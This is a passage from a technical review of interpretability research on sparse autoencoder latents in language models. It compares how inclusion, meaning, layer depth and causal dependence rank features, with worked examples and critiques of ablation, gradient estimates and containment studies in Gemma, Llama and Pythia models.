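A latent for legal language might have an influence of 2 at each of the four positions, so each share is 25% and the nonlocality $H$ is $4 \times 0.25 \times 2 = 2$ bits. Raising 2 to the power $H$ gives the equivalent number of equally influential positions, which is about 1.2 for the comma latent and 4 for the legal one.

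Lin and colleagues average $H$ over a latent's strongest firings, normally the top 32. They usually include 128 tokens of text, so $H$ can be at most 7 bits.

Despite its name, nonlocality depends on how many positions matter, not on how far away they are. A latent that depends equally on a comma and the word just before it scores 1 bit, as does one that depends equally on a closing bracket and an opening bracket 100 tokens earlier.

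### Reach between layers and within a layer

In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, average nonlocality rises through the first half of the network and levels off at around layers 13–16. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in other Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The curve was similar when they applied the formula to the whole residual-stream vector instead of single latents. Much of the rise may simply be because more attention layers have moved information between positions by the middle of the network.

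A latent's layer is a poor guide to how much context the latent uses, because latents in the same layer differ a great deal. Sixteen latents from layer 12 ranged from 1.11 to 4.99 bits, equivalent to about 2 and 32 equally influential positions. A latent for the name "Robert" was at the low end, one for relative clauses scored 3.2 bits, and one for expressions of uncertainty scored about 5.

The ranking of latents by reach is fairly stable across different kinds of text, at least in Gemma. In layer 12, the rank correlations between encyclopedia articles, maths problems and Python code were 0.77 to 0.83. In a middle layer of Llama 3 8B, a latent's reach depends much more on the kind of text, and the average correlation was only 0.40, or 0.53 after correcting for measurement noise.

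### Injecting tokens and paraphrasing

Lin and colleagues compared nonlocality with two existing tests of whether a latent detects more than particular words. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason step by step, and about 100 latents that fire more often on reasoning text than on other text.

For the token-injection test, they took the words and short phrases on which each latent fires most strongly and inserted them into passages that contained no reasoning. They classed a latent as token-driven if this activated it strongly, and as context-dependent if it had little or no effect. In a random pair with one latent of each kind, the context-dependent one had the higher nonlocality 73–84% of the time, depending on the layer and SAE (an AUC of 0.73 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance). However, the averages were fairly close. In layer 10, they were 4.03 bits for token-driven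 latents and 4.57 for context-dependent ones.

The paraphrase test used two altered versions of each passage, one reworded without changing its meaning and one with its tokens shuffled, which kept the words but destroyed the meaning. A latent that detects meaning should keep more of its activation after rewording than after shuffling. Across 96 latents, this difference had a rank correlation of 0.27 with nonlocality. A correlation this large is unlikely to arise by chance ($p = 0.011$), but it is too weak to predict how any one latent will behave.

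Written descriptions are not a good guide to reach either. Two latents in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B had almost the same automatic description, about conditional language and uncertainty, but scored 1.44 and 5.09 bits. Lin and colleagues explain how this can happen with the example of "beauty". One latent might fire on the word itself, and another on the description of a beautiful scene, which takes more text to recognise. Similarity of decoder directions was a better guide. One of the latents closest in direction to the "Robert" latent was about smoking, but it also scored low, at 1.81 bits.

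### Specific words in the last layers

Features become more abstract with depth in the early layers. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) examines a model trained on medical records, whose tokens represent items such as lab tests and medicines. At layer 0, 45.7% of the latents fired on only one type of token, and 85.3% fired only on tokens from one category. By layer 6, the average latent fired on 29.9 types of token, and only 4.4% of latents were limited to one category.

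*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a similar progression for English. The latents in layers 0 and 2 were mostly for punctuation, function words and short phrases. Those in layers 4 and 8 were for longer phrases and clauses, and those in layer 15 were for writing styles and the structure of a discussion. However, these findings rely on interpretations of the latents, and such interpretations can mislead, as the "panic" descriptions did.

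A language model eventually has to predict a particular next token, so its most abstract features may come before its last layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) predicted that they would be in the middle layers, and cited preliminary evidence that changing activations there was the most effective way to flip the sentiment of the output.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) looked for latents tied to specific tokens without running any text through the model. They compared each latent's encoder direction with the embeddings of input tokens to see which tokens would activate it, and its decoder direction with the output vectors to see which next tokens it promotes. They counted a latent as token-specific if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar vectors, and if a few tokens stood out clearly from the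 rest.

In Llama 3.1 8B, latents for specific input tokens were very common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third of the network. Latents for specific output tokens were almost absent in the first layers but made up more than half of the latents in the last layer. In Gemma 2, which uses the same vectors for input and output tokens, token-specific latents were common in the early and late layers and less common in the middle by both measures. The percentages depend on the chosen thresholds, but the patterns across layers were largely the same when Liu and Deng changed those thresholds.

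The output-side latents also affect predictions. In 88–100% of pairs, ablating one changed the model's score for its top token more than ablating a comparable latent without a specific token did. One such latent, in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, promotes "your" and its equivalents in other languages. The model may take many steps to work out that "your" should come next, but this feature is about as specific as an early-layer feature for the same word. The last layers of image networks are similarly tied to the categories in their training task.

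A latent can also respond to something general and promote something specific, or the reverse. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes what activates a latent separately from what it promotes, for 215 latents from five layers of Gemma 2 2B. In 70.7% of cases, the two descriptions did not express the same concept, though the exact percentage is uncertain because the study relied partly on language models to write and classify the descriptions. One latent in layer 12 responds to tourism but promotes particular destinations, such as Malibu and Puglia. One in layer 0 responds to Mswati III, the king of Swaziland, but promotes general words for royalty, such as "Prince" and "King".

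### Whether wide context makes a feature abstract

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) describes abstract concepts, in the cognitive science sense, as those with no single referent that people can perceive, such as justice and theory. Abstractness in this sense doesn't depend on how much text a feature has to read. A latent that fires on the word "justice" can represent an abstract concept even if its nonlocality is close to zero, while one that fires when several brackets remain open depends on tokens spread through the text but isn't very abstract.

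The tests by Lin and colleagues are better evidence that nonlocality measures dependence on context than that it measures abstraction. Token injection tests whether a latent needs context, which is close to what nonlocality measures by definition. Paraphrasing is closer to a test of abstraction because it changes the wording while keeping the meaning, but its results correlated only weakly with nonlocality. In the late layers of Gemma 2 2B, token-specific latents become more common again while average nonlocality stays roughly level, which also suggests that nonlocality and abstraction are different.

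Human ratings would allow a more direct test. Chlapanis and colleagues found latents in Gemma 3 whose activations correlate with people's ratings of nouns on dimensions such as emotion and social content, at about 0.6 to 0.8 for most dimensions. Researchers could use the same method to check whether latents with high nonlocality respond more to words that people rate as abstract.

Until then, a low nonlocality score is probably more informative than a high one. A latent with a high score could represent an abstract concept, an open bracket or a specific next word. But if a latent is described as "sarcasm" and nearly all the influence on it comes from one token, the description is probably wrong.

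## Causal dependence between features

A language model may detect commas in one step and sarcasm in ten without using commas to detect sarcasm. Comparing the depths of two features therefore doesn't show whether the network uses one to compute the other. The fourth criterion, causal dependence, concerns that link. Causal experiments can support three different claims about features A and B:

1. Production: the network uses A to compute B.
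2. Dependence on removal: B changes when a researcher ablates A.
3. Effect coverage: A promotes most of the outputs that B promotes.

Feature A is lower-level than feature B when the network uses A to produce B. The usual test is to ablate A and check whether B changes, although ablation can miss a real link or suggest a false one. Effect coverage is a relation between the features' effects on the model's output, so it can hold even when neither feature influences the other.

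### How ablation and patching work

To ablate a latent, researchers subtract its contribution from the activation, let the later layers run, and compare the result with an ordinary run. If latent $j$ fires at strength $f_j$ and has decoder direction $d_j$, the activation changes from $a$ to

$$a' = a - f_j\,d_j$$

Researchers can then measure either the model's output or a later feature. Only the later feature gives direct evidence of dependence between features.

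Setting a latent to zero can put the model in a state it never reaches on real text. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) generally recommends patching instead, which replaces an activation with one from a run on a second prompt. The second prompt determines which parts of the model patching can identify. For example, patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden identifies parts that distinguish the two leaders, but not parts that only represent that the answer is a country.

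Broad features are easy to miss because replacing a token with a similar one can leave them unchanged. For example, replacing a comma with a full stop doesn't change a "punctuation mark" feature, so a test of that feature should replace the comma with a word.

### Two circuits with the same firing sets

The fact that one feature fires whenever another does cannot show which of them the network computes first. Two small networks that classify images of single characters illustrate why. The only punctuation marks in the images are commas, full stops and question marks, and each feature is 1 when it fires and 0 when it doesn't.

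The first network detects each mark separately and then combines the results. If $c$, $s$ and $q$ stand for "comma", "full stop" and "question mark", then "punctuation mark" is

$$p = c \text{ OR } s \text{ OR } q = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - c - s - q)$$

This formula extends a two-input one from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). The ReLU gives 1 if no mark is present, so $p$ is 0, and gives 0 if at least one is present, so $p$ is 1.

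The second network detects punctuation marks directly from the pixels and then picks out commas by a detail of shape, $h$, which is a small hook below the line. The letter "ç" has a similar hook, so the hook alone doesn't identify a comma. The network therefore computes

$$c = p \text{ AND } h = \text{ReLU}(p + h - 1)$$

The two features fire on the same characters in both networks:

| Character | "Comma" | "Punctuation mark" |
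|---|---|---|
| , | 1 | 1 |
| . | 0 | 1 |
| ? | 0 | 1 |
| ç | 0 | 0 |

"Punctuation mark" has perfect coverage of "comma" in each network. Lift and masked cosine similarity also come out the same, because they depend only on these activations. Yet the narrow feature is upstream in the first network, and the broad feature is upstream in the second. Ablation at a comma distinguishes them:

| Ablated feature | First network (OR) | Second network (AND) |
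|---|---|---|
| "Comma" | "Punctuation mark" stops firing | "Punctuation mark" still fires |
| "Punctuation mark" | "Comma" still fires | "Comma" stops firing |

A third network could compute both features directly from the pixels, so ablating either one would not affect the other. Language models may well treat commas this way, since a comma's embedding can already contain both features.

### When ablation misleads

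Suppose the OR network read two characters at once and saw the ".," in "etc.,". The "full stop" and "comma" features would both fire, so ablating either one would leave "punctuation mark" on. A researcher who ablated features one at a time would conclude that neither affected "punctuation mark".

The remedy is restoration, which starts from an input without punctuation and switches on one feature at a time. In the OR network, switching on either feature turns on "punctuation mark". Restoration fails in the AND network, because switching on "punctuation mark" without the hook does not produce "comma". *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that removal finds every input to an AND gate, restoration finds every input to an OR gate, and both find every input to a gate that adds its inputs.

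Real models have redundancy of this kind. When researchers disable an attention head that copies a name to the output, a backup head that normally does little may take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where backup components made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so only about 30% of it was visible in the ablation.

Ablation can also suggest a dependence that the network doesn't have. Two latents in one SAE describe the same activation, so neither is computed from the other. But if a researcher subtracts the comma latent's contribution and runs the encoder again, the punctuation latent's score changes by $-f_c\,(w_p \cdot d_c)$, where $w_p$ is its encoder direction. If $w_p$ and $d_c$ overlap, the punctuation latent may stop firing, even though the change reflects only how the SAE encodes the activation. Most of the parent-child pairs that researchers find by coverage come from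 a single SAE, so causal dependence doesn't rank them.

Absorption causes a related problem in later layers. In Gemma 2, ablating the latent for "short" also removes the information that the word starts with S. A later feature that changes as a result may depend on the letter rather than the word.

### Estimating effects from gradients

Ablating thousands of latents one at a time requires a separate run for each. Gradients give an estimate for all of them from one forward pass and one backward pass. Let $F(a)$ be the quantity of interest, such as a later feature's activation or the log-probability of an answer. The first-order estimate uses its gradient, $\nabla F(a)$:

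$$F(a - f_j d_j) - F(a) \approx -f_j\; d_j \cdot \nabla F(a)$$

For example, if a latent fires at strength 2 and $F$ rises by 0.3 for each unit added along the latent's direction, ablating the latent should lower $F$ by about 0.6.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tested this estimate on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with tasks such as naming capitals and subtracting numbers. Among ablations that had any effect, the estimate had the right sign 91–97% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 17–35% for predictions from a linear probe on the activations. Part of that gap arose because the probe used only the last token. When a latent fired only on earlier tokens, the probe predicted no change, which counted as wrong.

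The formula treats the model's response as a straight line, so it fails where the response bends. At ".,", the ReLU in the OR network receives −1, where the function is flat, so the estimated effect of removing both marks is zero, although removing them would turn "punctuation mark" off. Guo and colleagues found that the approximation also fails for large changes to language models' activations. When they pushed them along a latent's direction by the latent's maximum strength, the estimate nearly always had the right sign. At five times that distance, the actual effect per unit differed from the estimate by more than half for most latents.

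Getting the sign right is also easier than ranking latents by importance. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.838 between a gradient-based ranking of 1,000 latents in Gemma 2 2B and the ranking from exact patching. With zero ablation, the correlation was only 0.36. The importance ranking can therefore depend heavily on the kind of intervention.

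Activation statistics are a poorer substitute for interventions. Guo and colleagues prove that these statistics generally cannot determine an intervention's effect, because activations on ordinary text may never vary in the direction of the intervention. For example, two latents might always fire together at the same strength while the output depends only on the second. A probe trained on the first latent would predict that raising it by 1 raises the output by 1, but raising it alone would have no effect.

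In one example from Gemma 2 9B, chosen for its contrast, the prompt was "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that ranked first on a statistical importance score barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it from 35% to 40%.

### Feature circuits and layer order

A feature circuit is a graph that links features by their causal effects. Ameisen and colleagues built such graphs from transcoder latents. In a single forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A feature in layer 12 can therefore influence one in layer 3 only in a later pass, after the model has added a token to the text.

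Within a single forward pass, a feature in a later layer can't affect one in an earlier layer, but an earlier feature doesn't necessarily affect a later one. For example, a comma feature in layer 3 may have no effect on a legal-language feature in layer 12, even if the two often fire on the same contracts.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitLasso, which predicts each later latent's activation from earlier latents, with a penalty that keeps the number of links small. Layer order determines only which way a link must point, and the regression determines whether to include it. On a benchmark of circuits between model components, CircuitLasso was about as accurate as gradient-based methods and needed much less computation. But it uses only activations from ordinary runs, so if two earlier latents always fire together,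 it cannot determine which one a later latent uses. Yin and colleagues therefore present the links as a map of dependencies and do not claim to measure each causal effect.

In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested links between features by ablation. The main experiment used Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov ablated 30 latents in each of four layers and measured the change in every latent of every later layer. On average, ablating a latent in layer 0 affected 2,459 later latents, compared with 615 for a latent in layer 15. The latent with the widest effect was for Golgi organisation, a broad cellular process, and it affected 8,028 later latents.

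This does not establish that broad features come first and the rest of the network builds on them. Latents in layer 0 had 17 later layers to affect, while those in layer 15 had two. Per later layer, the early latents had fewer effects on average, about 145 compared with 308. Kendiukhov also chose latents that were easy to annotate and did not compare broad ones with narrow ones.

The same study compared ablation with co-activation, a measure of which latents tend to fire together. Co-activation linked 91–95% of the later latents that ablation affected to some earlier latent, but it also linked about 89–95% of all latents in those layers, so the overlap is close to what chance would produce. The overlap therefore gives little support to Kendiukhov's claim that the two methods validate each other.

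Total effects don't reveal a circuit's structure. In one circuit, a DNA-damage latent in layer 0 affected a similar latent in layer 5, which affected a cell-division latent in layer 17. The layer-0 latent also affected the layer-17 latent, and Kendiukhov describes this as a connection that bypasses the middle layer. But ablating the layer-0 latent could change the layer-17 latent entirely through the layer-5 latent. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching for such cases. It passes a change to one chosen component at a time, which separates direct effects from indirect ones.

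### Shared weekday neurons

Some hierarchies appear in how features affect the output. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) found features by breaking down a layer's MLP activations into groups of neurons that fire together. In GPT-2, the features for the days of the week shared a core set of neurons, and each also had neurons of its own.

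Researchers gave GPT-2 Large the prompt "I think that", amplified one set of neurons at a time, and measured the change in each day's logit, the score the model gives to a possible next token.

| Amplified neurons | Change for own day | Changes for the other six days |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
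| Friday | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

Amplifying the shared neurons raised all seven days, by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying a day's own neurons raised that day and lowered the other six, except in two of the 42 pairings, where Thursday's neurons raised Wednesday and Saturday's raised Sunday. Tuesday's neurons lowered the other days more than they raised Tuesday.

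The shared neurons thus have a broad effect ("some day of the week"), and the others narrow it down. This resembles the geometry that Park and colleagues describe, in which a child is its parent plus a refinement. But it differs from the OR and AND circuits because all these neurons are in the same layer, so neither group computes the other. Their effects combine in later layers and at the output.

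### How effect coverage compares parents with children

Shafran and colleagues then tested whether parents generally share their children's effects. They started with 50 nouns and used ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, to find related concepts. They had a language model write 873 sentences about these, factored the MLP activations for the sentences into 500 features, and factored those features into 200 broader ones. A lower-level feature counted as a child if it contributed at least 2.5% of a parent.

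They amplified each feature separately on 20 prompts and listed the tokens whose logits rose most. If $T_{50}(P)$ is the parent's top 50 tokens and $U$ is the combined set of each child's top ten, then

$$\text{effect coverage} = \frac{|T_{50}(P) \cap U|}{|U|}$$

For example, if two children promote 20 different tokens between them, and nine of these are among the parent's top 50, effect coverage is 0.45.

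In Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 0.46 for 93 parents, compared with 0.05 for parents paired with random lower-level features. In Gemma 2 2B, the average was 0.37 for 67 parents, compared with 0.00 for random pairs. Children of the same parent promoted almost entirely different tokens, so the parent was not simply matching a single list of tokens shared by all its children.

These results show that parents and their children have related effects, but they are weaker evidence that the parent's effects are broader. The parent's list has 50 tokens and each child's has ten, so the parent can cover a child more easily than a child can cover the parent. Shafran and colleagues do not report the test with lists of equal length or with the roles swapped. Most of the relations in the data are between a part and a whole, such as a tyre and a car, so a high score doesn't show that the child's concept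 is a kind of the parent's.

The random baseline also doesn't rule out the possibility that parents cover their children's effects simply because they are combinations of them. The parents come from factoring the child features again, so each parent is roughly a weighted combination of its children. Suppose a parent is the average of two children, and one raises "tyre" by 4 while the other leaves it unchanged. If the effects add, the parent raises "tyre" by 2, which may be enough to put "tyre" in its top 50. An average of two unrelated features would cover their effects in the same way. Shafran and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy is not an artefact of their method, but testing that would require parents made from random combinations of features.

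As in the weekday experiment, parent and child features come from the same layer, so effect coverage here doesn't show which feature the model uses to compute the other.

### Broad triggers and narrow effects

A feature's input breadth is the range of inputs that activate it, and its output breadth is the range of outputs it promotes. An SAE's training loss does not require the two to match.

A latent could fire at the end of many kinds of phrase, such as greetings, list items and clauses that begin with "although", and promote only the comma that is likely to follow. Another latent could fire only on the word "the" and promote thousands of nouns. Liu, Li and colleagues describe a real example of a general trigger with specific effects, a tourism latent that promotes particular destinations.

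The same latent can also have different effects in different contexts. Ablating it always changes the activation along the same direction, but later layers may respond differently depending on the rest of the text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied this in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They looked for latents that fired on at least 90% of the prompts in a task, such as copying a word from earlier in the text. They then ablated each latent in many prompts and compared the changes in the logits.

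Across four tasks and three SAEs, Hoang and colleagues made 239 such selections. In 159 cases, the effects fitted none of the patterns they tested for. Of the other 80, 74 had effects scattered in many directions, and only three had effects that pointed consistently in one direction. They suggest that this is because the right output changes with the prompt. For example, a latent that helps with copying should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. It fires broadly and has a narrow effect each time, but its effects would look broad if listed across all prompts.

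Scattered effects can be strong. In one task, the model had to learn from the prompt which labels went with which words. Ablating nine of the selected latents together reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating nine other latents that fired about as often and as strongly reduced it only to 93.6% on average.

Latents tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects confined to a few directions. But even among these, only 25 of the 10,632 latents with enough data had effects in one consistent direction. An effect-coverage score measured on a small set of prompts may therefore not apply to other prompts.

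### Whether rarely firing features matter

A feature's average effect over a text depends on how often it fires and how large its effect is when it does. Suppose a punctuation latent fires on 20% of tokens, and removing it raises the model's prediction error by 0.01 on each of them. A latent for a rare chemical fires on only 0.1% of tokens, but removing it raises the error by 1 on each. Averaged over all tokens, the punctuation latent has the larger effect, 0.002 compared with 0.001, even though the chemical latent's effect is 100 times as large where it fires.

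Multiplying a latent's average activation by the model's average sensitivity to it does not give the average effect of ablating the latent. Guo and colleagues show that the error can be especially large for rare latents. If a latent fires at strength 10 on 1% of tokens, and the relevant gradient is 0.5 on those tokens and zero elsewhere, the average first-order effect of ablation is $-0.01 \times 10 \times 0.5 = -0.05$. Multiplying the two averages gives $-0.1 \times 0.005 = -0.0005$, which is 100 times too small.

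Sarkar and Deka compared firing rates with gradient-based importance scores across 20 SAEs. In three of the four SAE designs, latents that fired rarely tended to score as more important, with rank correlations between −0.70 and −0.10. In the fourth, TopK, which fixes how many latents fire on each input, the correlation was +0.74. Firing rate therefore does not reliably indicate importance in either direction. The gradient-based scores also agreed only weakly with zero ablation when Sarkar and Deka compared the two.

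When the dictionary for Gemma 2 2B was enlarged from about 16,000 latents to about a million, the number of latents that fired on more than one token in 10,000 grew 15.6-fold, but the number above a fixed importance threshold grew only 4.35-fold. This suggests that many latents in a large dictionary have little effect individually. Feature splitting could produce the same pattern by dividing one important effect among several latents, each below the threshold. The result also depends on the threshold. In one check, with the threshold lowered to a tenth, the number of important latents grew 21-fold.

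Large ablation effects can also be misleading, because some of them are caused by the SAE. In many models, a few extremely large values put most of the variation in the activations along one direction. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that SAEs often reconstruct this direction from several latents whose other components cancel out. Removing one latent breaks the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, even if that latent represents nothing the model uses separately.

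In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents with the largest ablation effects had no match in a second SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, which raised the share of the top 50 with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Gemma 2 models did not have the problem.

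*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that rare latents survive better than frequent ones when researchers delete some of a model's weights. Their survival does not show that the model's output depends on them.

A latent's firing rate also varies with the text. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) describes a latent that fired at more than 50 positions in one passage and at none in another. Researchers who compare firing rate with causal importance therefore need to measure both on the same texts.

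## Where the four criteria disagree

The four criteria can give different orders even when every measurement is exact. This invented example uses 1,000 tokens of text and a network with four features:

| Feature | Tokens where it fires | Layer | What the network computes it from |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Comma" | 50 | 1 | The current token |
| "Punctuation mark" | 120, including all 50 commas | 2 | "Comma" and features for other marks |
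| "List comma" (a comma separating list items) | 20, all of them commas | 8 | "Comma" and the surrounding words |
| "Formal register" | 600, including 48 of the commas | 10 | Word choice and sentence structure |

For simplicity, each feature's layer number is also its computational depth, meaning the network can't compute the feature in fewer layers. "Formal register" fires on all 20 list commas and on 84 of the 120 punctuation marks.

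Under the inclusion criterion, with a coverage threshold of 90%, "punctuation mark" is a parent of both "comma" and "list comma", and "comma" is a parent of "list comma". "Formal register" is also a parent of "list comma", and of "comma", because it fires on 48 of the 50 commas (96%). It covers only 70% of the punctuation marks, so "formal register" and "punctuation mark" remain unranked relative to each other.

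The lift of "formal register" over "comma" is 0.96/0.60 = 1.6, compared with 8.3 for "punctuation mark" over "comma". A feature that fires on 60% of tokens can't have a lift above 1.67, so 1.6 doesn't indicate a weak association. Commas in this text occur mostly in formal passages, but a comma is not a kind of formal register.

"Punctuation mark" is broader in meaning than "comma", which is broader than "list comma". "Formal register" is neither broader nor narrower than any of them.

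Depth ranks all four features, from lowest to highest: "comma", "punctuation mark", "list comma", "formal register". Causal dependence only ranks "comma" below "punctuation mark" and "comma" below "list comma", because the network uses "comma" to compute those two features and doesn't use any of the four for anything else.

| Pair | More general by inclusion | More general by meaning | Lower-level by depth | Lower-level by causal dependence |
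|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, punctuation mark | Punctuation mark | Punctuation mark | Comma | Comma |
| Comma, list comma | Comma | Comma | Comma | Comma |
| Punctuation mark, list comma | Punctuation mark | Punctuation mark | Punctuation mark | Unranked |
| Comma, formal register | Formal register | Unranked | Comma | Unranked |
| List comma, formal register | Formal register | Unranked | List comma | Unranked |
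| Punctuation mark, formal register | Unranked | Unranked | Punctuation mark | Unranked |

The first two rows show that a more general feature can be either higher-level or lower-level than a more specific one. "Punctuation mark" is more general and higher-level than "comma", while "comma" is more general but lower-level than "list comma". "List comma" is the narrowest of the four features, but it is deeper than both "comma" and "punctuation mark".

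### When the four orders would agree

Inclusion and meaning agree if each latent fires on exactly the tokens its concept applies to, and if the texts are varied enough to separate concepts that only happen to occur together. Absorption breaks the first condition, and the second fails for "formal register". Adding 1,000 tokens of chat messages with 50 commas, none in formal passages, would cut the coverage of "comma" by "formal register" from 96% to 48%, while its coverage by "punctuation mark" would stay at 100% in any text.

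For causal dependence to agree with meaning, the network must compute one feature from another only when one is a kind of the other. It must also always compute in the same direction, either from general to specific or from specific to general. The invented network does both, computing the more general "punctuation mark" from "comma", as in the OR circuit, and the more specific "list comma" from "comma", as in the AND circuit.

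Depth agrees with causal dependence if the shortest route to each feature runs through the features it depends on. But if the network could also detect list commas in one step from the raw tokens, "list comma" would be shallow even if the network normally computed it from "comma".

Even then, depth ranks pairs that the other criteria leave unranked. The four orders can match completely only if the features form a single chain. For example, a network might detect punctuation marks, then the commas among them, then the list commas among those. All four criteria would put these features in the same order, with the most general at the lowest level. In a branching hierarchy, depth can at best avoid contradicting the other criteria.

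Depth sometimes rises together with one precise kind of abstraction, the consistency of a concept's direction across contexts. A theorem by Yang and colleagues shows that this consistency increases from layer to layer when the targets are more abstract than the inputs. They also tested the prediction on recordings from the visual system of macaque monkeys, and both concepts they examined were more abstract in this sense in area IT than in V4, which comes earlier. Neither result links depth to generality, because a direction can be the same in every context whether its concept is broad or narrow.

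### Containment between layers in Pythia

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, applied several of the criteria to the same latents in two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They trained SAEs on four layers of each model at seven points in its training, and matched latents between those points by their firing patterns. They called a latent a persistent carrier if they could trace it through at least four of the six points after training began. They found 51 carriers in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one, most of them broad latents that contained many others.

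They then drew a graph of containment between layers. They linked one latent to another only if coverage was above a threshold, the parent fired more often than the child, the lift was above 2, and the link survived in at least 80% of 30 random resamples of the tokens. By the end of training, 64% of the active latents in Pythia-160M and 53% in Pythia-410M could be reached by following links from at least one carrier.

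These percentages probably overstate how much the carriers contain. Coverage above a threshold is not transitive, so a latent several links below a carrier may rarely fire when the carrier does. The lift condition may also have excluded few false parents, because the formula in the paper divides coverage by the firing rates of both latents, whereas lift divides it only by the parent's. In the invented example, this would raise the score of "formal register" over "comma" from 1.6 to 0.96/(0.60 × 0.05) = 32, above the cut-off of 2. If the code follows the printed formula, the condition lets through the kind of false parent it should exclude.

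One carrier shows how inclusion and depth can conflict. It is a latent in layer 8 of Pythia-160M that fires most strongly on words such as "If", "However" and "Following" at the start of a sentence, and it has 243 descendants in the graph. Of the 15 direct descendants that Stecher and colleagues list, four are in layer 2, four in layer 5 and seven in layer 8. By inclusion, the layer-8 latent is the parent of the layer-2 latents. But layer 8 comes after layer 2, so the network can't have used the parent to compute those children. (The paper's methods section allows links only from earlier layers to later ones, so this example does not follow the stated procedure.)

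The layer numbers don't show that the network computed the parent from the children either.

Stecher and colleagues go further and say the carriers "recruited" the latents beneath them during training. Their evidence is that new latents appeared that fired only on tokens where an existing carrier also fired. But a latent that fires on a large share of tokens will overlap with many new latents in this way whether or not it helped to form them, so supporting the claim requires an intervention during training.

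### Are the links taxonomic?

Stecher and colleagues also tested whether the links join a category to its subcategories. For each link, they compared the eight tokens on which each of the two latents fires most strongly. They called the link taxonomic if the two lists shared at least four tokens, and predictive otherwise. Of the 916 links in the carriers' part of the graph, 99.6% were predictive and only about four were taxonomic. On average, the two lists shared less than half a token.

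This test would misclassify most true taxonomies. The eight strongest tokens for a punctuation latent might include full stops, question marks, colons and brackets but no comma. The test would then classify the link from "punctuation mark" to "comma" as predictive, although every comma is a punctuation mark.

The problem gets worse the more children a parent has. Subcategories usually have different top tokens, such as "sparrow" and "owl". The parent's list has eight places and each child needs four, so at most two such children can pass. If a bird latent had ten such children, the test would label at least eight of the links predictive. It labeled 95.2% of links outside the carriers' part of the graph predictive, so it gives nearly every link the same label. The small difference between links inside and outside that part could arise simply because carriers have more children.

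The layer-8 carrier is better evidence, because Stecher and colleagues also interpreted its descendants individually. They judged that only three were real specialisations of sentence-opening words and that the rest, including one that fires on hashtags and short function words, fell inside it because of how the text is distributed. This supports the claim that containment often isn't taxonomic, but it is a single case. The interpretations also rest on top tokens, and a latent that contains 243 others must fire on much more than the few words its description is based on.

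### What happens when researchers remove broad latents

The same study measured how much the model relies on these latents. Stecher and colleagues removed all the latents in a group at once, across all four layers, and recorded how much the model's prediction error rose compared with having the SAEs in place and nothing removed. They compared the carriers with two other groups of about the same size, non-persistent roots and leaves. Non-persistent roots also contain many latents, but the researchers could trace them through fewer than four points in training. Leaves contain no other latent.

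The table gives the increase in error in nats, with 95% confidence intervals. An increase of 0.90 nats means the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token falls to about 41% of its earlier value.

| Removed group | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | +0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | +0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Non-persistent roots | +0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | +0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
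| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | +0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

The comparison is between latents that contain others and latents that don't, at similar firing rates. The researchers chose leaves that fire about as often as the carriers do. Such leaves are unusually broad, since in Pythia-410M the median root fires on 4.8% of tokens and the median leaf on 0.9%. The result in the smaller model therefore doesn't show that broad latents matter and narrow ones don't.

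The results also change with model size. In Pythia-410M, removing the leaves did more damage than removing the non-persistent roots, and the confidence intervals are far apart. A latent's position in the containment graph therefore doesn't reliably predict how much the model depends on it. Removing the carriers did the most damage in both models, but in Pythia-160M their confidence interval overlaps with the non-persistent roots'.

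When Stecher and colleagues removed latents one at a time, they found no significant difference between roots, intermediate latents and leaves. They conclude that the carriers' importance is visible only when the carriers are removed together. This could happen if several carriers do similar work. However, the paper's appendix describes a different comparison from the one in the table. It divides the carriers into three groups of about 17 by how many other carriers each contains. With groups that small, the test could easily miss a real difference, and it does not compare carriers with ordinary leaves.

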